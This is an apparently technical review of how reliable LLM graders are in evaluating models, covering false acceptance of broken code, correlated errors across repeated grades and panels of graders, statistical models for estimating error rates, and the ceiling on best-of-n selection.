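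The approval rate for altered copies is also close to the 60.6% rate for the grader-trained model's invalid answers. This is reassuring because Fetanat could confirm that saved verdicts were matched to the right answers only for a sample from the original model.

The way language models work may partly explain why a grader might overlook one bracket. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a continuity theorem for a large class of these models. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token (a word or piece of a word), and differ in a small enough fraction of their other tokens, the model's probabilities for the next token can differ only slightly. A grader's one-character verdict is a single next token, so this limit concerns the verdict's probabilities too.

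The theorem can't predict the 72B grader's behaviour, because it doesn't give the size of that fraction for any actual model and because an inserted bracket can change the length of the prompt. Pasten and colleagues therefore tested small models on 100 valid Python functions, each paired with a version that differed by one token and had a syntax error. When asked to reply 1 if the code would compile and 0 if not, Llama-3-8B treated the two versions differently in 21% of pairs and phi-4 in none. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more sensitive. The proof doesn't extend to models whose written reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is one reason to think a grader that reasons before its verdict could do better.

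### What the approvals reveal about clustering

Fetanat doesn't report the correlation between grading errors on the same question. It can't be inferred from the high pass@128 either, because a grader that approves 60% of invalid answers will mark most questions as solved at least once in 128 attempts, whether its errors are independent or moderately correlated.

In the experiment where no answer could run, every approval was an error, so the results allow a rough check of whether errors were independent. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 60.2%, the chance of a question getting no approvals in 32 attempts would be 0.398³², which is practically zero. But 34 of the 421 questions (8.1%) got none, so the false acceptance rate must have varied a good deal between questions.

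The correlation this implies depends on how the rate varies across questions. If the rate was zero on those 34 questions and identical on all the others, ρ is about 0.13, which is roughly the lowest value that fits the two figures. Under the beta-binomial model, ρ is about 0.56. The 32 grades would carry as much information as about six independent grades in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Approval counts for each question would narrow this range.

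Even a precise value would not identify the cause. Sixteen questions had no approved answers before the experiment added any brackets, so the grader may have rejected their answers for some other fault, unrelated to the bracket.

### What a syntax check can and cannot detect

A parser can find this kind of damage without running the code or having any tests. Fetanat extracted the code from each answer and passed it to Python's own parser, then recomputed the LLM grader's scores so that an attempt counted only if the grader approved it and the code parsed:

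| Tested model | Answers that parse | Pass@128, LLM grader | Pass@128, LLM grader and syntax check | Pass@128, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.60% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Test-trained | 36.96% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Grader-trained | 33.10% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

The check restores a gap of about 30 points between the original model and the damaged ones. At pass@1, it lowers the original model's score by 0.19 points and the grader-trained model's by 40.51. Fetanat recommends publishing every LLM-graded score with the share of answers that parse. Here, an alarm threshold anywhere between 1% and 50% invalid answers would have separated the original model from the damaged ones.

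Failing to extract the code from a response before parsing it causes false rejections. When the parser received whole responses, including the formatting around the code, it accepted only 0.04% of the grader-trained model's answers instead of 33.10%.

Checking that code parses can't detect an off-by-one error or a misread question. The *BoT-GRPO* (2026) experiments on training models to write web apps give an extreme example. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), about 74% of the apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. Adding an LLM grader that read the code to judge whether it did the task removed the problem, since it caught different faults from the compiler and linter.

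A newer LLM grader has also missed structural faults. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade models' attempts to combine two programmers' conflicting edits. A rule-based check found five results that either didn't parse or declared something twice, and the LLM grader had accepted four of them. Five cases is a very small sample. The grader was also asked whether each result matched the developer's own solution in meaning, and it was given only the conflicting region, while the rule-based check covered the whole file.

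### Missing function names and the execution scores

Most of the gap between 97.15% and 44.18% for the original model probably comes from the tests rejecting correct solutions, rather than from the LLM grader accepting incorrect ones.

MBPP's tests call a function by a particular name. *MultiPL-E* (2022) explains that the benchmark's original prompts included these tests, so the model could see the name. Fetanat's prompts left the name out, so a correct function with a different name would fail. *Introspective X Training* (2026) measured the same problem in another model, whose MBPP answers passed 53.9% of the time when they used the expected name and 2.4% when they didn't.

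Fetanat then added the names to the prompts and had the original model make 128 new attempts per question. Its MBPP pass@128 rose from 12.45% to 79.38%, as the number of questions with no passing attempt fell from 225 to 53 out of 257. This is a clear case of repeated false rejections by a rule-based checker, because for most questions the model didn't guess the right name in any of its 128 original attempts.

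Combining the new MBPP result with the old HumanEval one gives the original model an execution pass@128 of about 85%, only 12 points below the LLM grader's score. This comparison is rough because it mixes two sets of answers and the LLM grader never marked the new ones. Fetanat didn't repeat the test with the damaged models, so the execution gap with names supplied is unknown. The naming problem doesn't affect the approvals of invalid code, which remain the study's firmest evidence of false acceptance.

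Tests can also be far too lenient. An earlier version of the checker could define HumanEval's test function without calling it, which let wrong programs pass. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found the same fault in a set of MBPP tests that other researchers had released. Every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag made the tests run, none of the buggy programs passed.

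### Would a current grader do better?

Qwen-2.5-72B is an old model, and the prompt told it to output only a one-character verdict. Both probably lowered its accuracy. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM graders could pick the correct one of two programs, repairs or tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a relative of Fetanat's graders that doesn't do extended reasoning, was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, was right 82.1% of the time.

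Recent graders seem to be much stricter about code. Farrag had six current models review short Python and Java programs without running them. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. Many of those rejections were justified, and correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rate to 3.7%. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) likewise found more than five false rejections for every missed bug when 12 models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog.

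These results suggest, but don't prove, that a current grader would approve fewer than 60% of broken programs. Farrag excluded programs that failed to compile, so the 1.0% doesn't cover syntax errors.

Even a 1% false acceptance rate is too high for pass@128 to be reliable. If grading errors were independent, a question that the model never solves would have a 72% chance of passing at least once in 128 attempts.

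## Grading the same answer several times

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single verdict can have the same grader mark each answer several times, then average the scores or take a majority vote. LLM graders sample their output, so a second run can reverse a verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes only if it meets every relevant item of a rubric, so a different verdict on one item can change the whole result. The benchmark's check on two graders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, therefore measures how often four runs agree.

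### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a grader accepts a particular wrong answer with probability p on each run. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* splits an LLM grader's error into a systematic part, which is the average error over many runs (here p), and a fluctuation that differs from run to run. The average of m independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, but its expected value is still p.

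A majority vote turns that average back into a verdict, so the result depends on whether p is above or below one half. The chance of a false acceptance is then:

| Chance on each run (p) | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 95% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

Taking a majority vote over several grades of a wrong answer nearly eliminates the error if the grader usually rejects that answer. If the grader accepts it 70% of the time, voting makes the error more likely, because a single grade has a 30% chance of being right and a majority vote has a lower chance.

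Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured both parts of the error as the number of gradings rose. Two small open-weight models each wrote 128 solutions per problem in maths, coding and puzzles, then scored their own solutions in repeated rounds. An error meant scoring a wrong solution at least as high as a correct one. If that happens with probability p for some pair, then

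p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19–28% while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the error. Extrapolating to unlimited rounds gave 91–99%.

Bias in this sense falls at first. Averaging brings each solution's score closer to its long-run mean, so more rounds make the right order more likely if the correct solution has the higher mean, and less likely if the wrong one does. One of the maths problems had two candidate answers, 576 and 1/576, and asked for the smaller. Of the 128 solutions, 67 gave the same wrong answer. One solution that answered 576 was graded alone 20 times and got a 10 in 19 of those runs. Twenty runs would therefore make an evaluator more confident in a mistake. The same solution averaged 2.60 when the grader saw it beside three others, so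 the error came from how the grader read the solution rather than from chance. These models were grading their own work, and a reference answer would probably have exposed this mistake.

Other studies find systematic errors larger than the run-to-run noise. In Alexander's study of data science projects, models scored their own submissions about 9 points higher than the other graders did. This gap was more than twice the typical difference between repeated marks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared ten runs of one grader with single scores from three different graders. On scales from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation was 0.04–0.05 between runs and 0.10–0.22 between graders. Averaging any one grader's ten runs would leave nearly all of the disagreement between graders.

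### The Google study: ten grades for each of 250 answers

Zhang and Martinez, both at Google, provide the most detailed measurements of how strongly repeated grades correlate. They took 150 answers from VerifyBench, about half of them correct, and 100 from the harder VerifyBench-Hard, of which 24 were correct. Each answer came with a question, a reference answer and a human label. A standard rule-based checker grades only 67% of VerifyBench correctly, mostly because it fails to recognize equivalent answers written in a different algebraic form.

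Seven open-weight LLM graders, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, graded each of 250 answers ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts. The first prompt was the benchmark's own, the second also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third left out the reference answer. This produced 52,500 grades, of which 94.2% contained a readable verdict.

For each grader and prompt, Zhang and Martinez calculated the share of the ten grades that accepted each answer. They then divided the variance of those shares by the variance that independent grades would have produced, which gives the design effect. Across the 21 combinations of grader and prompt on VerifyBench, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten grades were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the benchmark's own prompt, the results were:

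| Grader | False acceptance rate plus false rejection rate | Correlation | Value of ten grades | Value of unlimited grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 91% | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 0.711 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 0.812 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11% | 0.804 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9% | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
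| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The most and least accurate graders have almost the same correlation between their grading errors. Zhang and Martinez found no clear relation between this correlation and a grader's size or model family.

The graders' own difficulty ratings were little help in identifying the answers they misgraded. Accounting for the ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variance. Most graders rated almost everything easy, so their ratings carried little information.

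The study covers one family of benchmarks and no proprietary models, and Zhang and Martinez turned off extended reasoning wherever a model allowed it. They also treated the human labels as correct, although they found some that were hard to decide. The exact correlations may therefore not apply to a current frontier grader. However, a very repeatable grader that makes any errors should still have a high correlation.

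### Why the effective number of grades has a ceiling

The variance of the mean of k grades, with variance σ² each and correlation ρ, can also take the form

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The first term is the systematic part, which comes from differences between answers in how likely the grader is to err and doesn't depend on k. The second term is the fluctuation between runs, which shrinks as k grows. The variance therefore approaches ρσ², the variance of a mean of 1/ρ independent grades.

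For Qwen3-8B, ρ is 0.711. Collecting ten grades per answer instead of one would reduce the standard error of its estimated error rate by 14%, and unlimited grades would reduce it by 16%. Across all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and benchmark, the ceiling was between 1.04 and 3.13. These ceilings are extrapolations, because the study tested only ten grades per answer.

Zhang and Martinez's simulations, with the same 15% false acceptance rate and 10% false rejection rate as before, show what this does to majority voting. The share of answers graded correctly was:

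| Correlation between grades of one answer | One grade | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Ten times as many grades would improve accuracy by about a percentage point or less at the correlations found for most of the seven graders.

The ceiling applies to regrading a fixed set of answers. Grading new answers adds information that regrading can't, and it also averages out the run-to-run noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) broke down the uncertainty in the average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Noise between repeated runs contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grader contributed 43.8%. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), each tested model answered the questions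 three times, and each answer was graded three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between responses as between regradings, so the paper recommends spending the budget on more responses.

### Estimating error rates without human labels

Repeated grades might have another use. If a grader contradicts itself often, it must be making errors, so perhaps the pattern of agreement could reveal the error rates without any human labels. Statisticians have pursued this idea since the 1970s with *latent class models*, which treat the true label of each answer as hidden. The standard version works as follows:

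1. Count how many of the ten grades accept each answer.
2. Assume that the answers form two groups, right and wrong, in unknown proportions.
3. Assume that all grades within a group are independent. Each wrong answer then has the same chance f of acceptance on every run, and each right answer has the chance 1 − g, where f and g are the false acceptance and false rejection rates.
4. Find the proportion of right answers and the values of f and g that best fit the counts.

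The error is in the third step, which makes each group's counts follow a binomial distribution. Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader always accepts 95 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones and always rejects the rest. If it grades each answer ten times, the acceptance counts are 115 tens and 85 zeros.

If f is 20% and grades are independent, a wrong answer would be accepted ten times out of ten only about once in ten million. The binomial model assumes this independence, so it cannot plausibly produce 20 unanimous false acceptances. Its best fit is 115 right answers, 85 wrong answers and a grader that almost never errs. In fact, 100 answers are right, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The fit is wrong because, under the independence assumption, consistent grades imply an accurate grader.

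On the real grades, the model again underestimated the sum of the two error rates, in all 42 combinations and by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate computed from human labels. More grades per answer don't fix this. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true sum of 25%, the estimate was too low by 22.5 points with three grades per answer and by 21.6 with twenty.

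Zhang and Martinez replace the third step with the beta-binomial model, which was used in the 100-question example for different attempts at one question. Here each answer has its own chance of being accepted, which averages f across wrong answers and 1 − g across right ones. With a high ρ, ten acceptances can come from a right answer or from a wrong one that the grader reliably accepts.

On VerifyBench, the new model's intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 combinations and the false rejection rate in all 21. However, its intervals for the false acceptance rate averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial model. An interval that wide, such as 5% to 58%, may accurately reflect how much can be learned from the grades, but it is little help in correcting a score.

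**Why it needs five grades.** The model has four unknowns: the share of right answers, the two error rates and the correlation. With k grades per answer, the possible counts run from 0 to k, and their frequencies must add up to one, which leaves k independent numbers. Three grades are too few for four unknowns. Four grades give four equations, but these are not linear and can have two solutions. For example, the following two sets of values predict exactly the same counts with four grades:

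| | Share of right answers | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 50.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Second set | 25.1% | 38.3% | 5.3% | 0.71 |

Grading the same answer a fifth time separates them, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five grades are enough for almost all possible values. If the evaluator already knows the correlation, three grades are enough.

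### Where the beta-binomial model still fails

Even with enough grades in principle, estimates can be poor when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 1, all ten grades of an answer agree, so the data show only the share of answers accepted. That isn't enough to estimate three unknowns, however many grades are collected. Estimates get worse well before that point. In simulations with ten grades per answer and a true error sum of 25%, the estimates were 10 points too low at a correlation of 0.75 and 19 points too low at 0.9. Four of the seven graders had correlations above 0.75 under the benchmark's own prompt. The simulations used a simpler fitting method than the study of real grades, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the problem doesn't depend on the method.

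The model also requires a grader that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Otherwise, swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would fit the counts equally well. When the prompt left out the reference answer, all seven graders on VerifyBench-Hard accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and the model's intervals contained neither error rate for any of them.

Even when the condition holds, the size of the gap between the two acceptance rates matters a great deal. Zhang and Martinez sorted the 42 combinations by this gap and checked how often the fitted model ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%:

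| Gap between acceptance rates | Combinations | Right answer ranked higher | Average error in the estimated share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 points | 14 | 48% | 34 points |
| 20–50 points | 5 | 70% | 12 points |
| 50–80 points | 13 | 85% | 5 points |
| Above 80 points | 10 | 96% | 3 points |

The method therefore works best for graders that need the least correction. An evaluator can't tell from the grades alone which row applies, but a small set of human labels gives a rough idea. In the combinations where graders favoured right answers, labelling 10% of the answers also cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 points to 2.7, though it didn't make the model any better at sorting the unlabelled answers. This reduction is somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Martinez picked labelled answers with nearly the same mix of right and wrong as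 the whole sample, which an evaluator who didn't yet know the labels couldn't do.

### Where repetition improves the verdict

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found a modest gain from regrading. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same command-line task and score each on a 20-step scale. They calculated each score as an average over the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each step. The successful attempt scored higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% with the average of 16, so the extra evaluations removed about a ninth of the errors. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that recur from run to run on the harder examples.

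Repetition helped a conventional grader more, because it reports one whole-number score and often gives both attempts the same number. It tied 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 5.5% with 16. In one pair, both agents had sped up a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same. Over 100 runs on a five-point scale, the conventional grader tied 88 times, preferred the right attempt 12 times and never preferred the wrong one. Averaging 16 such runs would favour the right attempt about 87% of the time. Noise helps here because it occasionally reveals a small preference that rounding hides. The probability-weighted score never tied, and one run of it did about as well as 16 runs of the conventional grader. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities may therefore get much of the benefit of repetition from a single run.

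Repeated grading could also make pass@k and pass^k more accurate. In the 100-question example, a 5% error rate that was independent across attempts raised pass@10 from 50% to 70.1% and lowered pass^10 from 50% to 29.9%. Suppose those errors are purely random, so that every text has a 5% chance of being misgraded on each run. Taking the majority of three grades for every attempt would then triple the grading cost but lower the error rate to 0.7%, bringing pass@10 to 53.5% and pass^10 to 46.5%, much closer to the correct 50%.

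But a grader's errors can be independent across attempts and still repeat each time it grades the same text. If the grader always misgrades 5% of texts and never misgrades the rest, pass@10 stays at 70.1% no matter how many times it grades each text. The graders in the Google study were closer to this second case.

Advice on how many votes to collect is often about how stable the verdict is. Yagubyan calculated how often a smaller vote would match the majority of all 50 verdicts on a question. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Yagubyan calls the mismatches incorrect outcomes, but measured them against the grader's own majority, and the study has no human labels for these questions.

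### Disagreement as a reason for human review

Repeated grading can also show which answers a person should check. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course. In their method, SURE, an LLM grader scores each answer 20 times, from 0 to 1 in quarter-point steps. The most common score becomes the grade, and the share of runs that gave it becomes the certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold, a person regrades the answer.

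Korthals and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. They simulated the review by replacing each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen human grader. A score counted as correct if it matched the human graders' most common score.

Low certainty helped identify incorrect scores. Most correct scores had complete agreement among the repeated grades, while agreement for incorrect scores was spread more widely over lower values. For GPT-4.1-nano, the oldest grader, making the sampling more random didn't improve single grades, but it helped voting and flagging because both rely on differences between the repeated grades.

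A follow-up with larger models and seven grades per answer separates the effect of voting from that of review. The table gives the share of students whose overall course grade fell within the range set by the human graders:

| Grader | One grade | Majority of seven | Majority plus review | Manual grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
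| Codestral 25.01 | 0% | 0% | 13% | about 50% |

Voting moved two students into the range for GPT-5 and three for Llama. Review helped more, partly because the replacement scores came from the same people whose grades defined the range. For Codestral, people redid about half of the grading, but 87% of the students still ended up with a course grade outside the range. Codestral must have given many of the wrong scores consistently, and the method misses such errors.

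Korthals and colleagues saw the same pattern in the main test. Runs often agreed unanimously or nearly so on a wrong score, so it was not flagged. All three small graders tended to mark students too low, and even after review their scores were about 3 to 5 percentage points too low on average. A grader that reads a rubric too literally will do so on most runs, and only disagreement between runs triggers a flag.

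The beta-binomial model gives a rough estimate of how many errors such a flag would miss. Suppose a grader accepts 15% of wrong answers on average and marks each one many times. At a correlation of 0.25, about 24% of the wrong answers accepted by a majority have at least 70% agreement, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss them. At a correlation of 0.75, it would miss about 81%. Raising the threshold would catch more of these errors, though never the unanimous ones, but people would also have to regrade more answers that were already correct.

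Agreement between repeated runs may not be the best available sign of whether a grade is doubtful. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared it with asking the grader how confident it was. The stated confidence matched the grader's actual accuracy better in all six conditions, and it didn't require repeated runs. Scores on both measures clustered near the top of the scale, so small changes to a fixed threshold can have large effects.

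Disagreement between repeated grades flags fewer errors when the grader is more consistent. GPT-5 gained only slightly from review because it tended to repeat its scores whether or not they matched the human ones. Pooling its grades with those of Llama and Codestral exposed more of the mistakes it made consistently. With pooling, 96% of course grades fell within the human range, but people still had to do about 60% of the original grading work.

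## Using several graders, and letting graders choose the answer

A panel pools verdicts from different models. If one grader always fails to check units, running it more times won't fix that, but a different model might catch the error.

The usual argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With graders that are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

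That argument depends mostly on the graders' errors being independent. If the nine graders' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the majority's accuracy under the beta-binomial model is about 84%, so the eight extra graders add 4 points instead of 18. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of juries made from repeated calls to one LLM to within 2 points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9.

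### Nine graders, about two votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks were about inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each of these tasks had 1,000 items, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

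| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single grader | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three tasks and matched it on the fourth. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even a unanimous vote was wrong 9.1% of the time.

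Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. Kohli estimated that ten human labels would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes if people differed only because the items were ambiguous. The panel was also equivalent to only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

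Kohli tried several ways to get more out of the panel:

- **More graders.** Five graders already provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the last four added only 0.22. Removing any one of six graders made the MNLI panel more accurate.
- **Different companies.** Errors by two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.
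- **Reasoning before the verdict.** This raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.
- **Cleverer vote counting.** Weighting graders by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent errors would have given.

Comparing the panel with its best member is a demanding test, because an evaluator needs labelled answers to identify that member. The average member was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel beat a randomly chosen grader by 4.5 points on average. The best grader also changed from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on RewardBench but was right on only 68.3% of MNLI items, so an evaluator who chose it for its RewardBench score would have done better on MNLI with the panel.

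Laddha and colleagues tested small graders on marking answers against a reference, which none of the tasks above involved. They formed all ten possible panels of three from their five most accurate models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single grader, and required three times as many calls. With 64,824 verdicts, the standard error is about 0.12 points, so the 0.06-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested when three graders criticized each other's verdicts and revised their own.

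Rubric scores show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score from three or four graders on seven sets of answers. The median was not clearly more accurate than the best single grader on any set. The study also examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a decision model, which is a cheaper and faster type of grader. The median of three LLM graders gave the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

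### A panel of 21 that beat its members

A larger panel at Amazon did better. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions under three prompts each, making 21 graders. The graders decided whether a description supports a claim about the product, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Silver Finish" supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight open.

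Across 12,726 products, the average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.36, so the 21 graders were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That is only slightly more than Kohli's nine. Yet the panel was right 95.2% of the time and its best member 92.1%. Smaller panels had the following average accuracy:

| Panel | Graders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
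| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

Scarinci and colleagues found that, for the same number of calls, adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt. The error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. This benefit from diversity isn't directly comparable with the apparently much smaller one Kohli found, because Kohli's pairs from one company were two different models rather than one model with two prompts.

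The panel's lead over its best member may be smaller than it appears. For 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label from the program that generated the data, without human review, because the panel agreed with it. If the program and the panel were both wrong, the panel's mistake counted as a correct answer. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels, and the results suggest that about 2.1% of all the labels are wrong in this way. Correcting for that lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single grader's accuracy could then be from 90% to 94%, depending on how often it disagreed with the wrong labels. The panel's lead would disappear if that grader was right on about three-quarters of the mislabeled products, which seems unlikely but possible.

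A panel with two or three effective votes can therefore be more or less accurate than its best member, depending largely on how far that member is ahead of the others. On SNLI, Kohli's best grader was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, so weaker graders with similar errors must often have outvoted it when it was right.

### Better models share more of their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this problem will not fade as models improve. The paper compares 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 on another, called Helm. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

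Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after accounting for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure of similarity, one that adjusts for accuracy.

Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the trend. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same mistake. As models improve, such questions will make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Better models also make fewer errors overall, so the trend doesn't mean that they share more errors in total.

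These models were answering questions, not grading. The results apply most directly to graders that have no reference answer, because such graders often solve the question themselves. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key to mark the others. Less accurate models scored too high because their wrong answers passed whenever they matched the grader's mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers got no credit on questions the grader got wrong.

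This means choosing accurate graders for a panel conflicts with choosing graders that make different errors. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven companies, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

### Best-of-n has a ceiling

In best-of-n, the grader both marks the attempts and selects which one to submit, so its errors affect the quality of the final answer as well as the score.

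Iyengar gives an exact formula for one model and one question. The method samples n attempts, picks one at random from those the grader accepts, and submits nothing if the grader rejects them all. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct, f is the false acceptance rate and g is the false rejection rate. The derivation takes four steps:

1. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − g).
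2. The grader accepts an attempt, right or wrong, with probability q = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.
3. An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability p(1 − g)/q.
4. The grader accepts at least one of n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Picking at random among the accepted attempts is the same as shuffling all the attempts and taking the first accepted one. The chance that the pick is correct therefore doesn't depend on how many attempts the grader accepted, and the two probabilities multiply:

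chance of submitting a correct answer = [p(1 − g)/q] × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays put. Success levels off at p(1 − g)/q, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model solves a question on 30% of its attempts, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | Grader accepts at least one | Submitted answer is correct |
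|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 65.2% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 98.5% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | almost 100% | 65.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 65.9% |

After eight attempts, more attempts help very little. If the same grader also marks the submitted answers, the evaluator will see the third column and conclude that the method works almost perfectly, even though a third of the answers are wrong.

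With a single attempt, a grader can only lower the score, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other answer to submit. Iyengar reports that on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the tasks, while submitting only those that an LLM grader rated at 0.5 or higher solved 25.1%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the grader's false acceptance rate and on how often the model solves the question. In the example, lowering the false acceptance rate from 20% to 1% raises the ceiling from 65.9% to 97.5%. If the model solves the question on only 2% of attempts, the original grader's ceiling is 8.4%, because nearly all the answers it accepts are wrong.

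**Clustering raises the average ceiling.** The 65.9% ceiling applies when the false acceptance rate is the same on every question. If the grader instead accepts 80% of wrong answers on a fifth of the questions and 5% on the rest, still 20% on average, the ceiling is 33% on the first group and 89% on the second, for an average of 77%. Concentrating the false acceptances on fewer questions leaves more questions where best-of-n works well, but more attempts barely help on the affected questions.

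Iyengar warns that the formula doesn't model near-duplicate answers. Such answers can push a repeatable grader's f for a question close to 0 or 1, so an average f from other questions may be a very poor estimate of it.

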